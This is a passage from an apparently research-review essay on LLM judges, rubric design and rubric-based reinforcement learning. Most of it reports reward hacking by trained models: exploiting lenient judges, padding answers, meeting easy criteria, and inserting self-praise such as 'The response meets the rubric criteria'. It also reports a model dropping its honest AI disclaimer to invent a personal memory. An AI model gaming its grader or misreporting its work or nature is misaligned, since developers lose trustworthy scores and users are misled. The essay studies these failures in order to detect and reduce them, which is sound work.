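Every large score involves Gemini, and one biased judge is enough to produce a high score for a pair. If GPT-4o is neutral and gives both students 50%, while Gemini gives its own student 70% and GPT-4o's student 30%, the score is about 21%, close to the published ones. Alternatively, GPT-4o and Llama may each favour their own students but have similar enough preferences that the effect cancels out. So these scores show that judges' preferences can follow the training data, but not that every judge favours its own students.

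Other results are consistent with students picking up features that the judge favours. The bias grew with the share of training data from the judge, and it was largest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn surface features, such as formatting. They also report that judges had difficulty recognising their students' answers, and that the bias was stronger on subjective questions. Neither hiding names nor making judges worse at recognising text would reduce this kind of favouritism. Developers also can't easily avoid related judges, because most companies don't disclose their training data.

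The experiment used no checklist, so how much of this favour would survive separate yes-or-no verdicts is unknown.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found further evidence that judges from different companies make the same mistakes. They gave several judges the same 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, all of which people had also graded. The judges included fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and Jev, a classifier that chooses among permitted verdicts without writing anything. On the errors Jev made most confidently, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with 50.3% expected from independent errors. On criteria with graded levels, the judges also agreed with one another more than with people. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noisy human grades or a shared habit of marking low could explain this second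 pattern. But some of the shared errors may reflect shared tastes, which a panel of judges would not cancel out.

### One impression behind several scores

The halo effect that Thorndike saw in army officers' ratings also appears in AI judges. *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered study, had twelve AI judges score 977 Portuguese school essays on five competencies. To separate a halo from real ability, it used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's strictness and the competency's difficulty, then correlated the prediction errors across competencies. If a judge that scores an essay's grammar above the prediction usually scores its argument above the prediction too, a general impression is probably affecting both scores. The average correlation was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

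The planned comparison with people suggested that AI judges have a stronger halo. Trained human raters averaged 0.148, which was 0.116 lower than the AI judges and just past the 0.10 difference that the plan required. But the human raters had graded different essays, in English, on different criteria. When eleven of the AI judges later graded those same English essays on the same criteria, the human raters had the stronger halo.

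| English essays | Median AI judge | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 in the first comparison. Their grades were the same in both comparisons, but the first statistical model used only human grades, while the second combined them with the AI judges' grades. With eleven AI judges and two people, the estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the AI judges' grades. A person who likes an essay more than those grades suggest will score it above the prediction on every criterion, and the method counts this as halo. That probably explains part of the reversal, and it would make the second comparison unfair to the human raters. The study treats the question as unresolved.

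Asking for each competency in a separate request roughly halved the median halo among the six cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six showed a smaller halo. But Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with separate requests than with the whole list in one request. If the halo were the main source of self-preference, separating the criteria should have reduced both. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and judges.

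A halo helps any answer that makes a good impression, so it isn't favouritism in itself. It adds to self-preference only if a judge's own answers make a better impression on it than equally good answers from other models. The essay study can't show whether that happens, because students wrote the essays.

### Judges that don't apply the criterion as written

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. It did better than chance on both medical and research questions. This could happen even with a perfect judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, more replies about fever would probably recommend plenty of fluids than explain Reye's syndrome.

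Their other experiments are more worrying. For each of 493 medical criteria, they had a small Mistral model write one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge, a small Qwen model from 2024, passed the first and failed the second only 37.7% of the time. When they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. The Mistral model also wrote the reversed criteria, so some of these and some of the paired answers may have been faulty, and larger judges may do much better.

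A judge can favour an author only if it reacts to something in the answer other than what the criterion describes. A judge that ignores the answer gives every author the same verdict. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from judges that had criteria written by human experts. One criterion required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one of the two answers lacked this, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. In another case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge picked a winner using a criterion of its own. A fixed sum of the verdicts on each criterion would have counted the failure in the first case and produced a tie in the second.

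Judges may also apply their own standard when a rubric describes a different one. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave five open models either only the names of the criteria or full descriptions of every score level. On a five-point scale, their best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, scored English learners' grammar 1.04 points lower than people did when it had only the names, and still 0.95 points lower when it had the full descriptions. A model presumably writes English that meets its own standard of grammar. If judges also apply their own standards despite the rubric when they grade AI answers, this would tend to help their own answers.

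When the judge had to score several criteria, the longer prompts usually reduced its agreement with people. On the learners' essays, which had six criteria, the 70B model's agreement fell from 0.321 to 0.235, where 1 is perfect. On another set of essays, where it gave a single overall grade, the descriptions raised agreement from 0.533 to 0.601. The researchers suspect that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another. There were exceptions, including the largest Llama model, which did slightly better with the long descriptions on the six criteria. A longer rubric is therefore not necessarily clearer to a judge. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that even small changes of wording that leave the criteria intact can shift a judge's preferences.

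The layout of a rubric also affects scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled the five score levels so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge that ignored position would choose each one about 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly neutral. The effect persisted with two-level scales. Changing the order of the criteria also shifted scores, in the most extreme case moving a criterion's average score by 0.80 points out of five.

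Averaging over ten orders of the score levels, instead of using one fixed order, changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for the nearly neutral GPT-OSS-120B, it changed on 21% to 38%, so many of the changes probably involved answers with almost equal scores. The judge scores every answer against the same list, so the order doesn't by itself favour a particular author. But the changes show that many verdicts are close enough for an irrelevant detail to decide them, and a judge's preference for its own style could decide them too. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the improvement in agreement with people that ten orders gave.

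### When a model writes the criteria

Experts are expensive, so developers often have a model write the rubric. Zhang and colleagues tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers. Human experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. Judges then chose the better answer with no rubric, with their own rubric, or with the experts' rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judges agreed with the human preference.

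| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |

The researchers selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is how a judge can do worse than guessing. The gap is probably smaller on everyday questions. Still, the same judges improved by 22 to 28 points when they used the experts' criteria instead of their own, so the criteria caused most of their errors with their own rubrics.

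The model-written rubrics included only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria across five generation methods, and 54% to 76% of their items matched none of those criteria. In one case, a user asked about savings on 120,000 over 30 years without giving an interest rate. The experts wanted the reply to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the calculation, so an answer that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed. On safety questions, judges using most of the model-written rubrics chose the right answer in only about 25% to 39% of pairs, compared with around 90% when using the experts' rubrics.

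Gaps like these could produce self-preference even if every verdict is correct. A model that omits the interest rate from its answer may also omit it from the criteria. In the fever example, suppose the model that wrote the reply also writes the rubric and includes only the three criteria on aspirin, Reye's syndrome and a suitable medicine. Even an impartial judge would then give the reply 12 out of 12 points instead of 12 out of 20. The overestimation ratio would not reflect this inflated score, because the judge passed no criterion that the answer failed.

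A model can write much better criteria when it has examples to learn from. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B pairs of answers with the better one marked, and had it propose criteria that separate the two. Their method collects these criteria in a shared bank, learns which ones are useful for which kinds of prompt, and picks six for each new prompt. With the selected criteria, the same model judged 82.8% of RubricBench pairs correctly, compared with 59.0% using criteria it wrote from the prompt alone and 83.1% using criteria written by experts. On safety questions it reached 83.8%, well below the 92.5% reached with the experts' criteria.

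So the models in RubricBench could probably express good criteria but not identify which differences mattered to people. The result may be somewhat inflated, because the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping texts, but the bank could still reflect preferences specific to that collection. The source of the examples matters for self-preference because pairs ranked by people bring in an outside standard, while pairs ranked by the model itself would reproduce its own preferences.

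There seems to be no published test of whether a model's rubric favours that model's own answers. Sun and colleagues suspect that criteria drawn from models' sample answers inherit those models' gaps and biases, but they didn't measure whether this raises those models' scores. RubricBench can't show whether this happens, because it compares judges' choices with human preferences and doesn't track whether the same model wrote both the rubric and one of the answers.

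The test would be fairly simple. Models A and B would each answer the same questions and write a rubric for each question, and people would check every answer against both rubrics, so that no AI judge's bias could interfere. Suppose A's rubrics give A's answers 0.80 and B's answers 0.70, while B's rubrics give A's answers 0.72 and B's answers 0.74. The double difference that Lin used for judges works here too:

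(0.80 − 0.70) + (0.74 − 0.72) = 0.12

On average, each model would then gain 0.06, or 6 points out of 100, from having written the rubric. Adding expert rubrics would show whether that advantage comes from criteria the models left out or from unnecessary criteria that their own answers happen to meet.

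## Gaming by models trained on rubric scores

In the experiments on judges so far, researchers varied the judge or the rubric and kept the answers fixed. If a judge occasionally makes a mistake on ordinary answers, a model trained with the rubric score as its reward can learn to trigger that mistake every time.

### From verdicts to a changed model

Researchers mostly use the algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used, called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, without seeing the rubric, and the judge's verdicts on the criteria give each answer a weighted score. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

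advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The training algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage slightly more likely and answers with a negative advantage slightly less likely, then repeats this on new prompts for hundreds of steps.

Suppose a model writes four replies to the fever question, and they deserve scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40. The average is 0.60, so training encourages the first reply, discourages the last and leaves the middle two alone. But suppose one of the middle replies says "Keep a close eye on him", and the judge counts this as a list of warning signs. That reply's score rises to 0.80 and the average to 0.65. Training then encourages it as strongly as the best reply and discourages the other middle reply, even though the two middle replies are equally good. If the judge makes the same mistake on other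 prompts, the model will learn to use the phrase everywhere.

### Judges that pass unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues separated two problems with training on rubric scores. The judge may mark criteria as met when the answer doesn't meet them, or the rubric may omit what matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the model's answers every 25 steps, but its grades were not used for training. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

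At each of these checks, the researchers looked at criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the check before:

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly passed criteria

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

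With the weaker judge, most of the credit the model newly gained late in training was undeserved. The rise in the undeserved share is harder to interpret, because the share can grow without the judge making more mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes 10 new criteria at every check while the number it rightly passes falls from 15 to 5, the share rises from 40% to 67%. HealthBench scores give clearer evidence of harm. The medical model trained with GPT-4o mini as judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its reward was still rising. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until the end of training.

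The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In a little over a third of them, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In another third, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state. In the rest, the judge accepted content that was related to the criterion but didn't meet it. Splitting compound criteria might prevent some errors of the first kind, but would also create more separate points to collect.

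Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges pass answers that lack the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o mini still passed 82.0% of the edited answers on that criterion, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, they passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. GPT-4o mini's pass rate was only 11 points lower after the required content was deleted than after general remarks were deleted. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

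A larger judge isn't always better. *QUBRIC* (2026) changed only the judge, keeping the rubrics and training settings the same, and found that a 32-billion-parameter judge was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter one and with a leading proprietary model. How accurately a judge applies the rubric seems to matter more than its general ability.

### Rubrics that leave out what matters

Even an accurate judge can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

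The stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced this damage too. In judgments made without the rubric, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o mini as the training judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel still rated the untrained model higher overall in all four runs.

The researchers suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria about whether an answer contains something, and 8.6% to criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or check that a fault is absent. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. This fits their explanation, but they didn't test it by training a model with more negative criteria. The trained model's answers were also much longer, so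 the size of the loss depends partly on how much the panel marks down long answers.

### Easy criteria in place of the important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets easy points make up for missing an important decision. In its main experiment, Doubao-mini graded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during 300 training steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the trained model two scores on HealthBench. Coverage uses criteria written for the particular conversation, much like the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to get emergency care.

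The experiment then kept the criteria the same and changed how they became a reward:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| The same groups, reworded and with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

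A failure clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a group's points however good the rest of the answer is. Adding a recommendation for a needless high-risk test to the untrained model's answers barely changed their score under the weighted sum but lowered it by 5.8 points under the reworded groups.

Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text. The model trained on reworded groups wrote about half as much and met both criteria.

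Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, about a third. The reworded groups recovered 10.8. Results for the plain groups varied by 3.6 points across three runs, so the differences between the last three rows may be due to chance. A single score for the whole checklist did about as well as the groups, so requiring every criterion in a group to hold was probably not what helped. In all three methods, no criterion earns points by itself.

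This complicates the case for analytic grading. Adding up criterion scores with fixed weights stops a judge from giving extra weight to whatever its preferred answer does well, but in training it also lets the model raise its score by meeting easy criteria one at a time. A developer might therefore want a separate verdict on each criterion when comparing finished models and a grouped or overall score when training one.

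Grouping doesn't fully solve the problem, since even the best version scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. Points still add up across groups, and no rubric lists every fault. The effect also varies by subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

### Hiding criteria at random

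A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. To counter this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left a random part of each rubric out of the reward and drew a new selection at every step. All answers in a group were scored on the same criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. GPT-4o mini graded answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about twenty times as much, graded the model on benchmarks outside the training data.

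With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached its best score from Claude on difficult medical questions, 31.2%, at around training step 240. Claude's scores then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising, to 72%. The gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In the table, "late" means the average over steps 400 to 600. The last column for each subject gives the share of criteria that only GPT-4o mini marked as met during that period.

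| Criteria hidden | Medicine: best | Medicine: late | Medicine: only GPT-4o mini passed | Science: best | Science: late | Science: only GPT-4o mini passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The medical gains are so small that another training run might not reproduce them, but the 7-point gain in science is more convincing. Smaller models mostly improved too, though the best share of criteria to hide varied. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 60% of the medical criteria hidden than with the full rubric.

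Stopping training in time would have helped more than hiding criteria. In science, the model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late-training average of any model trained with hidden criteria. That peak is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of many noisy checks, but probably not by ten points. However, the training judge's scores can't be used to decide when to stop, because they keep rising after the peak.

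An expensive outside judge can give that warning, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They had the model write answers while given the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This difference shrinks as the model internalizes the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

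Hiding criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two such criteria each have a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time, and the shortcut still raises the score the other 75%. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results by hiding similar criteria together. They also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group. On the medical benchmark, it did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the model was already gaming those criteria.

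### Repairing the rubric itself

RubricArmor (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rubric Armor*) is a method for finding and fixing loopholes in a rubric before training starts. One AI agent writes a bad answer that passes every criterion, a quality judge confirms the defect, and another agent revises the rubric until the answer fails. These steps repeat for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would pass an answer that puts Paris in Asia, so the revised rubric also checks the continent.

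Rubrics repaired this way picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly. Training on them also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the agents all ran on one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so an error it doesn't detect could survive every round.

*MetaRubric* revises the rubric during training. For example, it might replace "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location" after the model earned credit just for mentioning that guidelines vary by region. The judge also gives three scores for each criterion, for whether it is satisfied, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest counts. Fan and Yoon report gains over training with a fixed judge and rubric of 6 to 20 percentage points on a medical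 question-answering test, but only about 3 points on HealthBench's hard questions.

### Training with a related judge

Pombal and colleagues expected self-preference to do harm when a model trains on the verdicts of a related judge, but they didn't test this. Part of the bias should cancel out in GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If the judge adds 0.1 to every answer because a related model wrote it, the average also rises by 0.1 and no answer's advantage changes. Such a bonus can therefore distort a benchmark without affecting training. The bias does harm when it varies within the group, for instance when the judge prefers the answer that sounds most like its own writing. Training is also harmed when the judge misses errors that the model also fails to recognise.

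Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Judging the Judges*. They trained the same Qwen3-4B model with five different judges, each of which read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Before this training, the model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench.

| Training judge | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
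| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |

Qwen3-235B, the only judge from the trained model's family, came fourth. This gives no clear sign of a family effect, since there was only one such judge and the judges differ in many other ways. GPT-4o mini, another of the judges, also graded the results, but the ranking was similar when an unrelated model, GLM-5.3-Flash, graded them. Surprisingly, GPT-4o mini beat GPT-OSS-120B, which was the better training judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. The two studies trained different models, and only one used separate verdicts. HealthBench scores don't measure how much each model gamed its judge.

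Liu and colleagues then trained with pairs of unrelated judges. Training on the average of DeepSeek's and Gemini's scores gave 0.307, worse than DeepSeek alone. The result rose to 0.347 when training ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most. The best pair, DeepSeek with GPT-4o mini, reached 0.364 when training also gave more weight to the more confident judge. These gains may be partly luck. On a smaller set of questions, the DeepSeek and Gemini pair scored 0.314 when training ignored no answers, 0.273 when it ignored 2% and 0.330 when it ignored 5%. Such small changes in the data should hardly matter, so results probably vary by several points from one run to the next.

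A bias that varies within a group can do serious damage. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model with a larger Qwen judge and added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained self-praise. After training on medical prompts, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 when trained without the bonus and 42.8 before any training.

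Some planted biases took much longer to exploit than others. On instruction-following prompts, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words around step 116 and the bonus for self-praise around step 478. It tended to find a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. A related judge's preference for its own model family's style might be easy to exploit for the same reason, since the model already writes that way.

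Self-praise also emerged in training where nobody had deliberately added a bonus for it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3-32B as the judge. When asked to derive a physics formula, one model described a derivation without giving it and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of that model's answers for such claims. When the researchers told the same judge not to credit these claims and regraded the flagged answers, the model's average score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404.

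The judge's family can't be the whole explanation, because a second model with the same judge made such claims in only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score by just 0.005. The first model had started by imitating finished answers that a teacher model wrote with the rubric in view, while the second had written its own answers and learned from the teacher's preferences about each next word. A single added instruction caused the drop from 0.830 to 0.404, so developers should try that before switching to a different judge.

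### Models that grade themselves

Self-grading is the extreme case of using a judge related to the model being graded. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations. In one version, a frozen copy of the original model graded the answers. In the other, the model graded its own answers as it changed, so its grading standards could have declined along with its answers.

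That doesn't seem to have happened. On the hard questions, GPT-4.1 gave the untrained model 0.147, the model with the frozen judge 0.446, and two models that graded themselves throughout training 0.486 and 0.500. The self-grading model's agreement with physicians' verdicts did not decline during training, but its answers became less clear and concise. Because GPT-4.1 graded against the same kind of rubric, its scores would miss much of what such a rubric leaves out.

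Before training, Qwen3-32B gave its own answers a score of 0.288, almost twice what GPT-4.1 gave them. But Kimi K2, a model from another company, gave the same answers 0.250. If Kimi K2's leniency is typical of judges from other companies, self-preference explains at most about 0.04 of the 0.14 difference between Qwen3-32B's score and GPT-4.1's.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, found clearer signs of gaming. They trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. The copy's scores rose throughout, but from about step 120 they diverged from Claude Sonnet 4's. The two judges disagreed most clearly about cost and effort, with the copy rating the plans as increasingly efficient and Claude rating them as less and less so. Later plans also contained more unnecessary detail.

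This pattern doesn't require self-grading, since Qwen models trained with GPT-4o mini showed it too. Neither self-grading study compared its judge with an equally accurate one from another family. A proper test would train a Qwen model and a Llama model, each once with a Qwen judge and once with a Llama judge of similar accuracy. If the training judge's score exceeded an outside panel's by more when the judge and model came from the same family, that would be evidence for the effect Pombal and colleagues expected.

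### Outside judges and human experts

Most of these findings depend on an outside AI judge, which can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges on their panel with human graders in medicine and science, and found that they agreed with the humans about as much as human graders agree with one another in similar work. This agreement supports the panel's verdicts on single criteria, but not its preference for the untrained model when the panel judged without a rubric.

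Outside judges can disagree about whether training improved a model's answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 93.6%. In science, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and Luna in 90.3%. A developer using only DeepSeek would have concluded that the science training improved nearly every answer, while one using only Luna would have concluded that it made nearly every answer worse. A judge related to the training judge can also hide some of the damage. On the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as Doubao-mini found a smaller loss than DeepSeek did.

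In the largest human check, Goel and colleagues had 25 machine-learning experts compare the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's. But they judged the trained model's plan more feasible only 36.4% of the time. This was consistent with Claude's grading, which had rated the plans increasingly inefficient, and not with the trained model's own grading. Chance-corrected agreement between the experts and a panel of three AI judges was only 0.297, so even good outside judges were unreliable on single plans.

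The experts saw plans from step 100 because the researchers had used Claude's scores to choose a stopping point before the two judges diverged. The experts' verdict therefore supports rubric-based training that stops before that divergence, but it can't show whether the later plans were really worse, as Claude's scores suggest. The same experts could test this by comparing plans from step 100 with plans from the end of training, without knowing which were which.

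## Whether rubrics make answers cautious, padded or alike

People who say rubrics make answers conservative may mean that answers hedge and leave out risky claims, grow longer to cover every item, or, on open tasks, become more alike. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, a reply about a child's fever could be long and reckless, or short and full of disclaimers. The effects may come from the designer's choice of criteria, in which case different criteria could remove them.

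### Hedging and overconfidence

In theory, a model should become cautious when a false claim loses many more points than a true one earns. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) contains one of the plainest warnings from a developer about the opposite problem, too little caution. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had its K2 model grade its own answers during training by comparing them in pairs. The rubrics favoured brief, relevant replies in a neutral tone, with one clear answer if the user wanted a choice. Two stricter rules forbade replies from opening with praise for the question or explaining why they were good.

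Moonshot warns that these rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, so K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. It says this is because the rubrics reward decisive answers and the strict rules penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong". However, the published wording of those rules doesn't mention hedging. Perhaps K2, as the judge, applied the ban on self-praise to any comment on a reply's own reliability. Moonshot did not measure this effect, but comparing K2's stated confidence with its accuracy before and after this stage of training would show whether it occurred.

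Other criteria encourage caution. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at a HealthBench criterion that required a medical disclaimer and advice to consult an obstetrician before travelling. The model met it in none of eight answers before training, three of eight after ordinary rubric-based training, and all eight after training with RISE-RL, which shows the model the criteria it keeps missing early in training. This is a single case, but it suggests that a model adds disclaimers when they earn points.

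A model may also drop an honest disclaimer when the rubric discourages it. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, asked a Qwen model when in its life it had felt most alive. The original model replied that it doesn't experience emotions or personal moments as people do. The version trained for a plain narrative style described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. Its style rubric put an authentic voice above technical correctness and treated any hint of artificiality as a significant failure, so admitting to being an AI would probably have lost points. The rubric also called for short, plain sentences, but the reply included "My body was a symphony of ache". The researchers chose this example to illustrate style, so it doesn't show how often training removes such disclaimers.

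*ConRub-Med* (2026) compared yes-or-no scoring of medical answers with scoring that also deducts credit for incorrect content. The penalty produced the shortest answers of the variants tested. Reward during training was lower, but the average score on medical benchmarks rose from 49.26 to 51.51, which suggests that the model did not mostly leave out correct and useful claims.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) found something similar with a reward for precision, which discourages unnecessary material. A standard reward for coverage raised the share of "include this" criteria that answers met by 15.0 percentage points but lowered the share of "avoid this" criteria they met by 3.2 points. The precision reward raised the first share by nearly as much and the second by 5.7 points, so penalties don't have to make answers less complete. But these scores measure content, and a model could improve them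 while hedging more.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls its untrained medical model's answers conservative because they met few criteria but scored well on appropriateness. Training on a weighted sum made the model less conservative in that sense.

### Longer answers

The evidence for padding is much stronger. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum of the rubric's criteria made medical answers four times as long. Grouping the criteria and adding failure clauses improved appropriateness, but answers still grew from 3,000 to 9,800 characters during training.

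An experiment on the untrained model's answers helps explain the growth. The researchers added correct, relevant material that no criterion required. Under the weighted sum, this raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. It also lowered a separate score for avoiding redundancy by 25 to 38 points. The extra credit probably came from accidental overlap with the criteria or from a judge that gave higher scores to answers that looked thorough. In either case, a model without access to the rubric can generally raise its reward by adding more material.

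The choice of criteria can make this worse. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy style criteria by writing long, heavily formatted answers. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to include conciseness only if brevity was valued, and then only as an optional criterion. With their weights, meeting that criterion adds 0.3 points and covering one more essential fact adds 1.0, so a model scores higher by writing three more paragraphs to cover the fact, even if it then fails the conciseness criterion.

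But rubric-based training doesn't always lengthen answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports the average length of medical answers, and of the reasoning before them, under several rewards:

| Reward used in training | Answer length (tokens) | Reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 | 536 |
| Fixed-axis baseline | 601 | 503 |
| Rubrics written by people | 425 | 447 |
| Health-SCORE's rubrics | 364 | 422 |

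A token is a word or part of a word, and 683 tokens is just under 3,000 characters, so the original answers were about as long as those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Training shortened them, whereas it made the answers in that study four times longer. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that any list of criteria leads to padding. *Health-SCORE* cautions that short answers can still exploit shortcuts.

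A length penalty can control padding directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to reason about sound. With a rubric reward, the model's responses grew uncontrollably without a length penalty but stayed stable in length with one. Training on the final outcome alone shrank responses to almost nothing. Moonshot similarly limited length for K2 by setting a token limit for each type of task, then cutting off and penalising answers that exceeded it.

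### Strict instructions and creative writing

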